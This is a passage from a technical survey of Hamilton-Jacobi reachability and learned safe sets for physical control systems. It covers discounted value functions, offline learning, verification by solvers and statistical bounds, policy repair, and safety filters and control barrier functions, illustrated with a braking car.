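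*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, which explains the error. At γ = 0.8, the episode ends at once with probability 0.2, after one step with probability 0.16, and later with probability 0.64. The worst margins up to those points are 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and their weighted average is 0.26. The equation therefore has the same averaging problem that made ordinary rewards unsuitable.

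A faster car needs a higher γ because its failure lies further ahead. The table adds another doomed state, (6, 4), which becomes possible if the top speed rises to 4.

| State (p, v) | Undiscounted value | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), doomed | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| (3, 3), doomed | −0.5 | +0.26 | −0.11 | −0.46 |
| (6, 4), doomed | −0.5 | +1.31 | +0.45 | −0.40 |
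| (4, 3), safe | +0.5 | +1.26 | +0.89 | +0.54 |

Every discounted value in the table is higher than the undiscounted one. In general, discounting never lowers the value, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin still to come. An exact solution of the discounted equation can therefore misclassify a doomed state as safe, but not the reverse, and for a safety method this is the more dangerous error.

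A discount factor close to 1 may still be too low, because it applies to each step rather than each second. For example, the car with b = 8 needs 25 m to stop when it approaches a wall at 20 m/s. If the learner updates 100 times a second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to an average episode of about one second, less than half the time the car needs to stop. The exact solution then places the edge of the tube only about 13 m from the wall. At γ = 0.999 the edge is at about 23 m, and at γ = 0.9999 it is at 24.8 m. But at γ = 0.9999, reducing an error a hundredfold takes about 46,000 updates of every state.

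Capping the margin also helps, because large positive margins far from the obstacle cause most of the errors in the sign of V. The cap doesn't change the failure set. If the toy car's margin never exceeds 0.5, V(3, 3) becomes 0.5 − γ², which is −0.14 at γ = 0.8. A tighter cap makes the sign more reliable but gives the learner less information about how close it came to failure.

### An update that keeps the sign

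El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, remove the averaging altogether. For avoiding failure, and with one check of the margin per step, their update is

V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max_u V(s′) }.

The discount applies only to the future term. For the toy car at γ = 0.8, V(0, 1) is still −0.5, V(1, 2) is 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, and V(3, 3) is 0.8 × −0.4 = −0.32. The value of a state is now the lowest of the discounted margins γᵗg(sₜ) along the best trajectory. Since γᵗ is positive, discounting can shrink a margin but can't change its sign. The contraction argument works as before.

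The form of the update already existed. Ganai and colleagues give the same recursion with the signs reversed and credit it to Akametalu and colleagues. They also note that it matches the equation of Fisac and colleagues when the cost is 1 in the failure set and 0 outside it. El-Hajj and colleagues consider the 2018 formulation only an approximation of the reachable set and start instead from a discounted value function that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021. They add a proof that this value function is the unique fixed point of the update and the unique solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

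The discounted value has the correct sign, but if the margin is bounded and the horizon infinite, it is exactly 0 at every safe state, however far that state is from danger. Every margin along a safe trajectory is positive, but the factor γᵗ shrinks the discounted margins towards 0, so their infimum is 0. For the stopped car, V = min{0.5, γV} has only the solution V = 0. The usual rule of counting zero as unsafe would put the whole state space in the tube, so here only strictly negative values can mark a state as unsafe.

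Discounting also shrinks the values of doomed states towards zero. A doomed state that reaches a margin of −0.5 after k steps has a value of −0.5γᵏ. At γ = 0.8 and k = 20 this is −0.006, while safe states have a value of 0. A network with a typical error of 0.01 cannot separate the two. Moving the threshold below zero to allow for the noise would classify as safe the doomed states whose failure is furthest away. A finite horizon gives safe states positive values again, but these values shrink as the horizon lengthens. With a discount rate of 1 per second and a horizon of five seconds, a constant margin keeps only 0.7 per cent of its size.

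*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same fading in a related problem, where the value gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal safely. If the goal is many steps away, the bound is small even when success is likely. The proposed remedy divides the value by a compensation factor during optimisation.

### What the experiments establish

El-Hajj and colleagues tested their update on two systems. The first was a double integrator (a point on a line whose acceleration the controller sets) that had to reach a target. The second was a Dubins car (which moves at constant speed and can only steer) that had to avoid a circular region. The network had two hidden layers, of 64 units for the first system and 128 for the second, and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 16,384 states. Each update covered 0.1 seconds and checked the margin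 every 0.01 seconds. The paper lists a discount factor of about 0.951, but its stated discount rate of 1 per second would give 0.905.

For the double integrator, the learned values closely matched a numerical solution, but the controller can reach the target from everywhere, so there is no boundary to test. The Dubins car provides a better test of the sign of the learned values, and its learned boundary lined up with that of an undiscounted grid solution. The evidence consists of plots, without error figures.

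The training procedure, fitted value iteration, used known dynamics and tried every control in a finite list at each sampled state. El-Hajj and colleagues accept that this is closer to approximate dynamic programming than to reinforcement learning from experience. They also leave disturbances to future work.

They also do not prove that the training converges. Their proof covers the exact update, whereas training applies the update and then fits a network to the results. The fit minimises the average squared error over the samples, so it can increase the error at a particular state. The combined procedure may therefore not be a contraction. Existing error bounds for fitted value iteration apply to summed rewards, and extending them to this update remains an open problem.

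### Fitting a network to the differential equation

Another approach trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Bansal and Tomlin introduced the best-known version, DeepReach, in 2021. The network takes a state and a time and returns a value. At randomly chosen points, the program computes the network's derivatives, inserts them into the equation and measures how much the two sides differ. Training reduces both this difference and the error at the end of the horizon, where the value must equal the margin. The method needs no grid and, over a finite horizon, no discount.

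This requires a formula for the dynamics, because the equation contains the product ∇V · f. It also requires accurate slopes, so DeepReach uses sine functions inside the network instead of the usual piecewise linear ones. El-Hajj and colleagues use the same type of network for their update. They note that such training enforces the equation locally but does not by itself characterise the whole solution as a unique fixed point. The boundary can therefore be misplaced even when the average difference is small, especially since errors near the end of the horizon carry over to all earlier times.

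Later work has tried to keep the finite horizon while dropping some of these requirements. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains in stages over a bounded horizon, so that the undiscounted value spreads backwards from the end of the horizon without diverging. It therefore needs no discount, but allows one for tasks with a goal, where discounting gives a denser signal and favours early arrival. As with grid-based methods, a horizon that is too short misses some states from which failure is unavoidable.

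### Learning from fixed data

*Offline* methods learn only from recorded transitions, which avoids trial and error on systems where mistakes would cause real crashes. The data contain only a few of the possible actions in each state, so the network has to estimate the values of the rest. Taking the maximum over controls selects the highest estimate, so an overestimated value for an untried action can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable.

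A common remedy is *expectile regression*, which averages the values of the actions in the data, giving more weight to the better ones. The result lies between the value of the typical recorded action and that of the best one. If the weighting is mild, the learned value underestimates what the best controller could do, and the estimated tube is too large.

#### A safe set for emergency driving

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, applied this remedy to data from a production car. Five professional drivers made more than 300 manoeuvres to avoid a stationary obstacle. Mirroring and shifting the recordings expanded the data to about 4.4 million transitions, with roughly 35 per cent of the trajectories ending in a collision. The state has six dimensions: forward speed, sideways speed, rate of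 turn, and the relative position and heading of the obstacle. The margin covers collisions and loss of stability, so a car that misses the obstacle but spins also counts as a failure.

The program learned the value with Fisac and colleagues' equation, using a discount of γ = 0.99. Its expectile setting of 0.8 gave actions safer than the current estimate four times the weight of riskier ones. It also sampled states near the boundary more often. The discount makes the tube too small and the mild expectile makes it too large, but Jiang and colleagues do not measure which effect is stronger. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the learned tube grew longer in front of the obstacle as the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, as expected. However, they show the tube only in two-dimensional slices and do not compare it with a grid solution.

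They also say the set accounts for disturbances. Their equations include the worst disturbance, but the training target uses the recorded next state, so the network learned only from disturbances that occurred during the tests.

A driving policy trained in simulation with a cost based on the learned set avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in all ten runs, compared with seven out of ten when the cost used only the present margin. Neither version collided, so the improvement was in returning to the lane. In a road test at about 15 m/s, the policy trained with the learned set had a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner and controller. Because the road test compared two complete driving systems, it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the set.

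#### Replacing values with yes-or-no labels

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) introduces MoViL, which trains a classifier for each pass of the grid's marking procedure instead of learning discounted values. The first set contains every state that is safe now. In each later pass, a recorded transition counts as a positive example if it involves no violation and leads to a state in the previous set. After k passes, the set should contain the states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps. Labels are always 0 or 1, so they do not shrink as the horizon grows.

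A later pass can still remove a doomed state that the classifier kept by mistake, but a safe state removed by mistake never returns, and its loss may lead to the removal of the states before it. MoViL therefore keeps any recorded state that was actually followed by k safe transitions. It keeps other states if the estimated probability that a recorded action leads to safety is at least 0.1. Training stops once the share of states in the set levels off.

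Wang and Zhang prove that the ideal sets shrink to the true safe set. They prove a weaker result for the learned sets. If the dynamics are deterministic and the classifier's errors are bounded, every state that remains is truly safe, and no state is lost if the recorded behaviour from that state stays safe often enough. They then compare three methods on a Dubins car, using an independent solution on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points as the reference. One of the methods, FISOR, is an earlier offline method that combines discounted updates with expectile regression. The comparison measures overlap, which is the area shared by the learned and true safe sets divided by the area they cover together.

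| Method | Data or dynamics | Overlap | Doomed states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 200,000 transitions | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | Known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 200,000 transitions | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL has the greatest overlap, but its lead over El-Hajj and colleagues' update is about as large as the variation between its own three training runs. It also accepts twice as many doomed states, which matters more for safety than overlap. Its clear advantages are that it needs no model of the dynamics and trains about 65 times faster.

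FISOR rejects many safe states but accepts none from which failure is unavoidable. Wang and Zhang attribute this to a zero threshold that does not match the true boundary. But discounting as Fisac and colleagues do would shift the boundary the other way, so estimating the best action from limited data is a more likely cause.

The test was also too easy to show how discounted values fade. The car moves at speed 1, its tightest turn has a radius of 1, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.8. A car heading straight for the centre can still turn away until it is about 0.7 from the edge. Any closer, and it hits the obstacle within about a second even with the best turn. At a discount rate of 1 per second, the margin at contact is then multiplied by a discount factor of more than a third. A system whose failure becomes unavoidable ten seconds before it happens would be a much harder test, because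 the factor would be 0.00005.

Wang and Zhang also used MoViL to screen the actions of a separate policy on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. The average cost stayed below the limit on every task and was the lowest of the seven methods compared. Since the limit allows some violations and the tasks have no reference solution, these results are stronger evidence that the estimate is useful than that it is accurate.

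### Choosing a method and recognising failure

When the dynamics are known and the state has at most about four dimensions, a grid is still the better choice. The network of El-Hajj and colleagues took about 50 minutes to train on the three-dimensional Dubins car, while the solvers that Weekly and Bayen timed took less than a second on a three-dimensional pursuit problem. The hardware and the problems differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of several thousand. In higher dimensions, a program can use known dynamics to fit the differential equation or to try every control at each sampled state. It can also use them to search for the worst disturbance, which recorded transitions cannot provide.

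If the dynamics are unknown but a simulator is available, Q-learning with a discounted safety equation is the natural choice, because training can include as many crashes as needed. The result holds for the simulator, including any errors in how it models brakes or tyres. If only fixed data are available, the estimate can be reliable only where the data contain both dangerous situations and good escapes from them, both of which are rare in recordings of careful driving.

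With the equation of Fisac and colleagues, training usually starts with a moderate γ, which makes learning fast and stable, and raises it towards 1 in stages. When converted to seconds, the final average episode length of 1/(1 − γ) steps should be many times the duration of the slowest escape manoeuvre. If the tube still grows when γ rises, the tube for the previous value left out states from which failure is unavoidable. The exact solution of the sign-preserving update does not require this schedule, but a γ close to 1 keeps its negative values large enough in magnitude for a network to represent.

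Some faults show up without any reference solution:

- **Values above the margin.** In all these equations the value can never exceed the present margin. Any state where the network returns a higher number is an error, and any failure state with a positive value is a serious one.
- **Values crowded around zero.** For the sign-preserving update this is normal among safe states, but if states shortly before a collision are there too, the boundary consists mostly of noise.
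- **A boundary that moves between training runs.** If different random starting parameters give different tubes, the training has not settled, even if the loss is low each time.
- **Changes in the wrong direction.** Higher speed towards an obstacle or weaker brakes should enlarge the tube.
- **A safe set that keeps shrinking.** In a method that works pass by pass, either the horizon is still too short or early mistakes are spreading.

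A low training loss does not rule out any of these faults. The loss measures how well the network satisfies its equation at the sampled states, and the dangerous errors may lie in states that training rarely samples.

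## Checking a set that was learned

A learned safe set is valid if it meets two conditions:

1. The set contains no failure state.
2. From every state in the set, some available action leads to another state in the set.

If there are disturbances, the action in the second condition must lead back into the set whatever the disturbance does within its bound.

### Why the two conditions are enough

The first condition means that a system starting in the set has not failed. The second means that some action takes it to another state in the set, and the same holds there, so the system can avoid failure forever. It is therefore enough to check a single step from every state in the set instead of endless trajectories. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls the conditions constraint satisfaction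 and forward invariance. It checks a fixed policy, so the action in the second condition must be the one the policy chooses.

In the example of the car on whole numbers, with γ = 0.8, the discounted equation wrongly gives the doomed state (3, 3) a positive value. From there the car can only reach (1, 2) or (0, 3), which both have negative values, so (3, 3) fails the second condition. The state (6, 4) is also doomed, but it passes at first because braking leads to (3, 3), which still counts as safe. It fails only after (3, 3) is removed from the set. Because each correction can expose new violations, the whole set has to be checked again.

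A valid set always lies inside the true safe set, but it may be much smaller, and even the empty set meets both conditions. A state outside a valid set may therefore still be in the true safe set.

A learned set's accuracy on test states does not establish whether it is valid. Even if a set classifies 99.9 per cent of random test states correctly, the system can still leave it from one of the remaining 0.1 per cent. Such errors tend to lie near the boundary, where a controller seeking reward often operates, so a long run there gives the system many chances to reach one. In a two-dimensional example, Yang and colleagues found many violations near the boundary before they corrected the set. Conversely, one of the sets they verified, for a robot arm, is valid even though it contains only 40 per cent of the states from which its policy stays safe. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time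 Systems* (2026) adds that standard training does not explicitly account for approximation errors, so certification needs a separate step.

### Proof by solver

A solver can prove both conditions for every state in a region by showing that no counterexample exists. A counterexample to the first condition is a failure state that the network gives a positive value. A counterexample to the second is a state with a positive value from which the policy leads to a state with a value of zero or below.

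The proof relies on bounds on the network's outputs. Many networks alternate weighted sums with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the sum 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and after a ReLU unit the result lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives bounds that hold for a whole box of inputs. If the upper bound on the value is negative, the box contains no part of the safe set and needs no further check. If the lower bound on the value of the next state is positive, every state in the box meets the second condition. If neither test succeeds, the program can split the box, as Tabbara and colleagues do with grid cells.

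Plain interval arithmetic often gives bounds that are too wide because it doesn't account for how quantities depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, it gives bounds of −1 and 1 for x − x, which is always 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tracks these dependencies over time by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances.

Yang and colleagues combine bounds with an exact search. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once the status of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check. The bounds show whether some units are on or off. For the rest, the solver works through the combinations, discarding groups that cannot contain a counterexample, until it finds a counterexample or proves that there is none.

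This search can take very long, so the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. The nine test systems had two to six state dimensions. The search still exceeded a two-hour limit on three of them until Yang and colleagues added a training penalty that reduced the number of linear pieces in the networks. The longest final proof then took about five minutes.

The solver also needs dynamics made of linear pieces. For the six systems with nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the dynamics, so the proof applies only to the imitation. They leave exact verification of the nonlinear dynamics to future work. *BernBRS* (2026) has the same limitation, since it computes certified inner and outer bounds on a network's backward reachable set but tests only empirically whether the network matches the simulator it approximates.

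Verification can still expose serious errors. In a task with a robot dog, a network trained by an earlier, unverified method classified a starting state as safe, but the policy hit an obstacle from there. The verified network classified the same state as unsafe.

### Why verified sets shrink

When the search finds a counterexample, further training is used to remove it from the set. A network's parameters affect many states, so this training also removes safe ones. Without a countermeasure, Yang and colleagues' set for a robot arm became empty, and their set for balancing a pole on a cart kept only 1.4 per cent of the safe states. An empty set passes the check, so a proof means little unless the paper also reports the size of the set.

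Their countermeasure uses states outside the set that satisfy the constraint and from which the policy enters the set in one step. A valid set stays valid when such a state is added, so training raises the values of these states. This enlarged both sets to about 40 per cent of the safe states.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to Q-functions. A safety filter can look up an action's Q-value without predicting the next state, so it needs no model while the system is running. The proof still needs a model, because the second condition concerns the next state.

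Li and colleagues train a policy network to propose an action, to show that a safe next action exists. If the Q-function rates the proposed action as safe, the condition holds. The test cannot accept an invalid set, but it can reject a valid one because it tries only one action.

Their Q-network multiplies features of the state by features of the state-action pair, because the effect of an action on safety depends on the state. They compared it with an ordinary network on four systems: a one-dimensional double integrator, a two-dimensional double integrator, a unicycle and a robot arm. The table gives the size of the safe set after training on counterexamples and after the final proof.

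| System | Ordinary network, trained | Ordinary network, verified | New network, trained | New network, verified | Loss in new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 | 33% |
| 2D double integrator | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 | 27% |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 | 10% |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 | 25% |

The new network kept a useful set on all four systems, while the ordinary network ended with an empty set on each, despite having more than twice as many parameters. For the double integrator, Li and colleagues also computed the true safe set, which was noticeably larger than the verified one. The systems were simple, with at most six inputs to the Q-function, and only the unicycle had nonlinear dynamics.

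### Statistical guarantees

For systems with more dimensions, engineers can sample states and bound the share of the set that is unsafe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this for tubes learned with DeepReach. They draw N states independently from a candidate safe set, simulate the learned policy from each one, and count the k runs that fail. They then choose ε and β such that

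Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate were ε. When the inequality holds, the unsafe share of the set is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β.

If no run fails, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this gives

N ≥ ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.999) ≈ 13,808.6.

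So 13,809 independent simulated starts without a failure are enough. If the true failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in a million. The number of starts needed does not depend on the system's dimension. A bound ten times lower needs about ten times as many starts, while squaring β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number. A single failure among the 13,809 runs would raise the bound to about 0.12 per cent.

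Lin and Bansal derive the result in two ways. *Scenario optimisation* chooses a solution that satisfies a random sample of constraints and bounds the probability that the solution will violate a new one. Here each simulated start supplies one constraint, and the method may discard the k that fail. *Conformal prediction* gives each held-out example a score, in this case how close a run comes to failure, and uses the ranking of the scores to predict how often a new example will exceed a threshold. Both methods give the same inequality, and Lin and Bansal prove that, in general, this form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation.

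Allowing a few failures can enlarge the set considerably. In a nine-dimensional problem with three cars that must not collide, a set with no observed failures had a volume of 0.56 and a guaranteed safety level of 99.999 per cent. Accepting some failures increased the volume to 0.81 and lowered the level to 99.974 per cent. One sample contained 731 failures in about 3.7 million runs. The guarantee is also of a weaker kind, because a set with known failures cannot pass a solver's check for the same policy.

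Better learning can also help. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, no part of the learned set reached 99.99 per cent until Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs. After that, a set with a volume of 0.19 reached it.

#### What a sample cannot show

The bound applies to states drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose the sample covers the set evenly and all the unsafe states lie in a band along the boundary, with the band making up 1 per cent of the set. An overall failure rate of 0.1 per cent then allows 10 per cent of the band to be unsafe. A controller that spends most of its time near the boundary would face a risk much higher than 0.1 per cent.

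Testing may also miss rare failures. If one starting state in a million leads to failure, 13,809 runs have about a 1.4 per cent chance of including a failure. The bound is still correct, but it does not show where the failure lies or how serious it is.

An error in the simulator affects every run, so more runs do not correct for it. A simulator that assumes a dry road, for example, never shows the crashes that ice can cause. Adding random disturbances to the simulation would not solve this either, because they rarely produce the worst sequence. Lin and Bansal simulate systems without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

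The set must also be chosen before the test. If an engineer keeps shrinking it until the same 13,809 starts all succeed, the simple calculation no longer applies. The engineer must then test the final set on a fresh sample or use a formula that accounts for the selection.

### Checking a trained policy with learned dynamics

A verifier can check one trained policy without a value function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, starts with a box of possible states and bounds where the policy and the dynamics can take them in one step. The new box contains every possible next state, and repeating the step gives a forward tube. A tube that stays clear of the failure set proves the policy safe over those steps, but if the tube touches the failure set, either the policy may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose.

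When the dynamics are learned, the proof also has to cover prediction errors. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* estimates a bound on these errors from held-out data and treats the error as an adversarial disturbance within that bound. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to set the bound. They record 1,000 new trajectories and measure how far the predicted states are from the real ones at each step. From these errors they calculate margins wide enough to contain an entire new trajectory with 90 per cent probability.

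They then test 2,000 fresh starting states. A start passes if the predicted trajectory, widened by the margins, stays clear of the failure set. If a share q of the starts pass, the probability that the policy stays safe is at least

(q − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where N is 2,000, α is the 10 per cent chance that the margins are too narrow, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of starts. Even if every start passes, the result is only (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83. The guarantee therefore still allows a failure probability of 17 per cent. Narrowing this gap requires a smaller α, which widens the margins and makes more starts fail the test.

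The theorem also assumes that the margins are reliable for each start, but calibration on random trajectories makes them reliable only on average. Subtracting α from the pass rate instead of multiplying by 1 − α would avoid this assumption, and the result would be nearly the same when most starts pass.

Ma and colleagues tested their method, which also trains the policy to be easier to verify, in seven settings. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it gave a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five methods they compared it with gave one beyond 20 steps, or one second. In the drone tasks, some of the other methods matched its guarantees, but only because their drones hardly moved. The analysis assumes that the controller observes the state perfectly.

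#### Bounds on actions in robot navigation

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in observation instead. A robot drives to a goal among eight obstacles, using distance readings from a laser scanner. For each state the robot visits, a verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the actions the policy could choose if every input were off by up to 0.01. The program then picks nine actions within those bounds and simulates each for one control interval. The "safety rate" is the share of states in which none of the nine leads to a collision.

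Only the bounds on the actions are proved. The collision check is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety" (He et al.). Because it checks only one interval ahead, it can pass a state from which a collision is already unavoidable.

The paper presents the safety rate as a way to find risks that average cost misses. Its policy had a higher average cost than the competing method RCPO (1.52 against 1.17), but also a higher safety rate (99.1 per cent against 97.4) and a lower collision rate (1.7 per cent against 4.0).

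Other results in the same paper show that the safety rate predicts collisions poorly. A policy trained without safety constraints had a safety rate of 98.4 per cent, higher than RCPO's, but it collided in 15 per cent of runs. When He and colleagues moved their own policy from simulation to a real robot, collisions rose from 1.7 to 8.0 per cent, while the safety rate stayed at about 99 per cent. Even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4 per cent of the states passed.

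### Repairing a policy that fails verification

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses a failed safety proof to find which of a controller's decisions to change. It looks for earlier decisions because blocking the last action before a crash does not help if a car is already too close to stop. Retraining the policy may prevent that crash but cause others. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and apply one action in each.

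The program computes a forward tube until it touches the failure set. It then searches for other actions at that step to keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches for a sequence of actions that is one step longer. It also records regions from which no available action can keep the system safe, and these form part of the backward reachable tube. Once it finds a set of changes that do not conflict, it edits only the affected cells and resumes verification.

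If the boxes for the next step all lie within those for the current step, the system can reach no new states and the proof holds for all later steps. Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller the program certifies is safe under the assumed dynamics. If the program stops without certifying a controller, a safe one may still exist.

In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five learned controllers and certified them for an infinite horizon. Most changes were near the boundary of the true tube, even when the program started with only the failure set. In a smaller version of the task, repair took 163 seconds when the program recorded no doomed regions, 29 seconds when it recorded them as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the exact tube from the start. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

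In another task, with a simulated car, the original controller did not fail in any of 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. If the runs were independent, they show only that the failure rate is below about 1.4 per cent, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. The possible violation may have been a real but rare failure or the result of loose bounds, and Kresse and colleagues do not determine which. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the controller passed verification. The method has so far worked only on systems with few dimensions.

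### Judging a claim that a system is "verified safe"

Someone judging such a claim can ask five questions:

- Which failure set does the claim use? In the lane-following task of Ma and colleagues, a car is safe if it stays within 0.7 m of the lane's centre and within 45 degrees of its direction. Other traffic plays no part.
- Which dynamics does it assume? The answer may be the real equations, a simulator or a network fitted to data. For a simulator or a network, the claim also needs evidence of how closely it matches the machine.
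- Which disturbances does it cover, and up to what bound? Wind, sensor errors and delays in the motors are separate matters. The analysis by He and colleagues covers small sensor errors, but their real robot also had to cope with delays.
- How long is the horizon? Steps need converting into seconds. A guarantee for one second is of little use for a car that needs 2.5 seconds to stop.
- What kind of guarantee is it, and for which starting states? A solver's proof covers every state in the verified set, so the size of that set matters. A statistical bound allows a certain failure rate and depends on how the engineers drew the sample. A pass rate on test states is a measurement and guarantees nothing about other states.

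## Using the set to keep a controller or a learner safe

An engineer with a reliable estimate of the backward reachable tube can place a safety filter between a controller and the machine. The filter overrides actions that would lead into the tube. It works with any controller, including a human driver, a route planner or a partly trained neural network.

### The filter step by step

At every decision, the filter does the following:

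1. It takes the action that the controller proposes.
2. It predicts the next state s′ under the worst disturbance within the bound.
3. If the safety value V(s′) is above a threshold ε, it applies the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it applies the safest action, the one with the highest V(s′).

If V is exact and the machine starts outside the tube, ε can be zero. The safest action then always keeps the machine outside, because any state where no action does so is already in the tube. A positive ε allows for errors in V.

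Suppose the car with b = 8 makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and approaches the wall at 20 m/s. If it does not brake, it will be 2 m closer at the next decision and will still need 25 m to stop. The filter therefore has to start braking no later than 27 m from the wall. A filter that checked only the current state would brake too late. At 26 m the car is still outside the tube, but one more step without braking takes it to 24 m, and from there it hits the wall at 4 m/s even under full braking.

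Delays add to this distance. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command, the car covers another 4 m, so the filter has to act with at least 31 m left. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, includes lead time for such delays among its conditions for safe switching, along with a justified recoverable region and rules for returning control.

Errors in a learned value function can also make the filter intervene too late. At 100 updates a second, discounting with γ = 0.99 put the edge of the tube only about 13 m from the wall. A filter with ε = 0 would start braking there, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s.

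A *rollout* filter instead simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking, and accepts the action only if the machine safely reaches a state known to be safe, such as standstill. If the simulator is accurate, a poor fallback makes the filter too cautious but not unsafe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters that use fallback manoeuvres by the set of states in which each stays inactive, a useful measure of caution.

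### Slowing down before the boundary

Switching at the boundary can make control abrupt. Suppose the controller never proposes to brake. At 27 m the filter brakes fully for one step, which leaves enough room to release the brakes for the next step. It then brakes fully again until the car stops 8 cm from the wall. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of chattering between extremes as a weakness of reachability-based control.

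A *control barrier function* (CBF) limits the control earlier. Let h be a differentiable function that is positive inside a set and zero on its border. It is a CBF if, at every state in the set, some available control u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −κ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and κ is a positive constant. Far from the border, h is large and may fall quickly. On the border it may not fall at all. If h always falls as fast as the inequality allows, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−κt) and never reaches zero.

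For the car, h = p − v²/16 gives ḣ = −v(1 − u/8), so the inequality becomes u ≥ 8(1 − κh/v). The table shows the least braking, in m/s², that each rule allows at 20 m/s.

| Distance to wall | Switching filter | CBF with κ = 10 per second | CBF with κ = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 35 m | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 26 m | 8 | 4 | 7.6 |

At κ = 10, the CBF starts to act at 27 m, like the switching filter, because h + 0.1ḣ is approximately the value of h one step later. At κ = 1, it starts at 45 m and increases the braking gradually. A smaller κ therefore gives smoother braking but interferes with the controller sooner.

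To change the controller's action as little as possible, the filter solves an optimisation problem at every decision:

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to ∇h · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −κ h(x),

where u_prop is the proposed control, u must stay within the machine's limits, and the dynamics are ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u. Because the control enters the dynamics linearly, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a *quadratic programme*, which computers solve quickly. At 35 m and κ = 1, the filter raises a proposed deceleration of 1 m/s² to 4 but leaves a proposal of 5 unchanged.

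*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the resulting control law is Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the state cannot cause a disproportionate jump in the control. This rules out the kind of switching described above.

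Smooth and minimal corrections matter most when a person is in control. *Safety with Agency* (2025) combines reachability with CBFs in a filter for assisted motor racing. The filter changes the driver's actions as little as possible and does not use an explicit model of the driver's intentions.

### From a safety value function to a CBF

A function needs more than the right sign to be a CBF. The distance p is positive outside the failure set, but when p is 10 m and the speed is 20 m/s, p falls at 20 m/s, and the inequality with κ = 1 allows at most 10 m/s. Braking takes time to reduce the speed, so no control satisfies the inequality at that state. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) calls a function like p a *candidate* CBF, which is valid only if it also satisfies the inequality.

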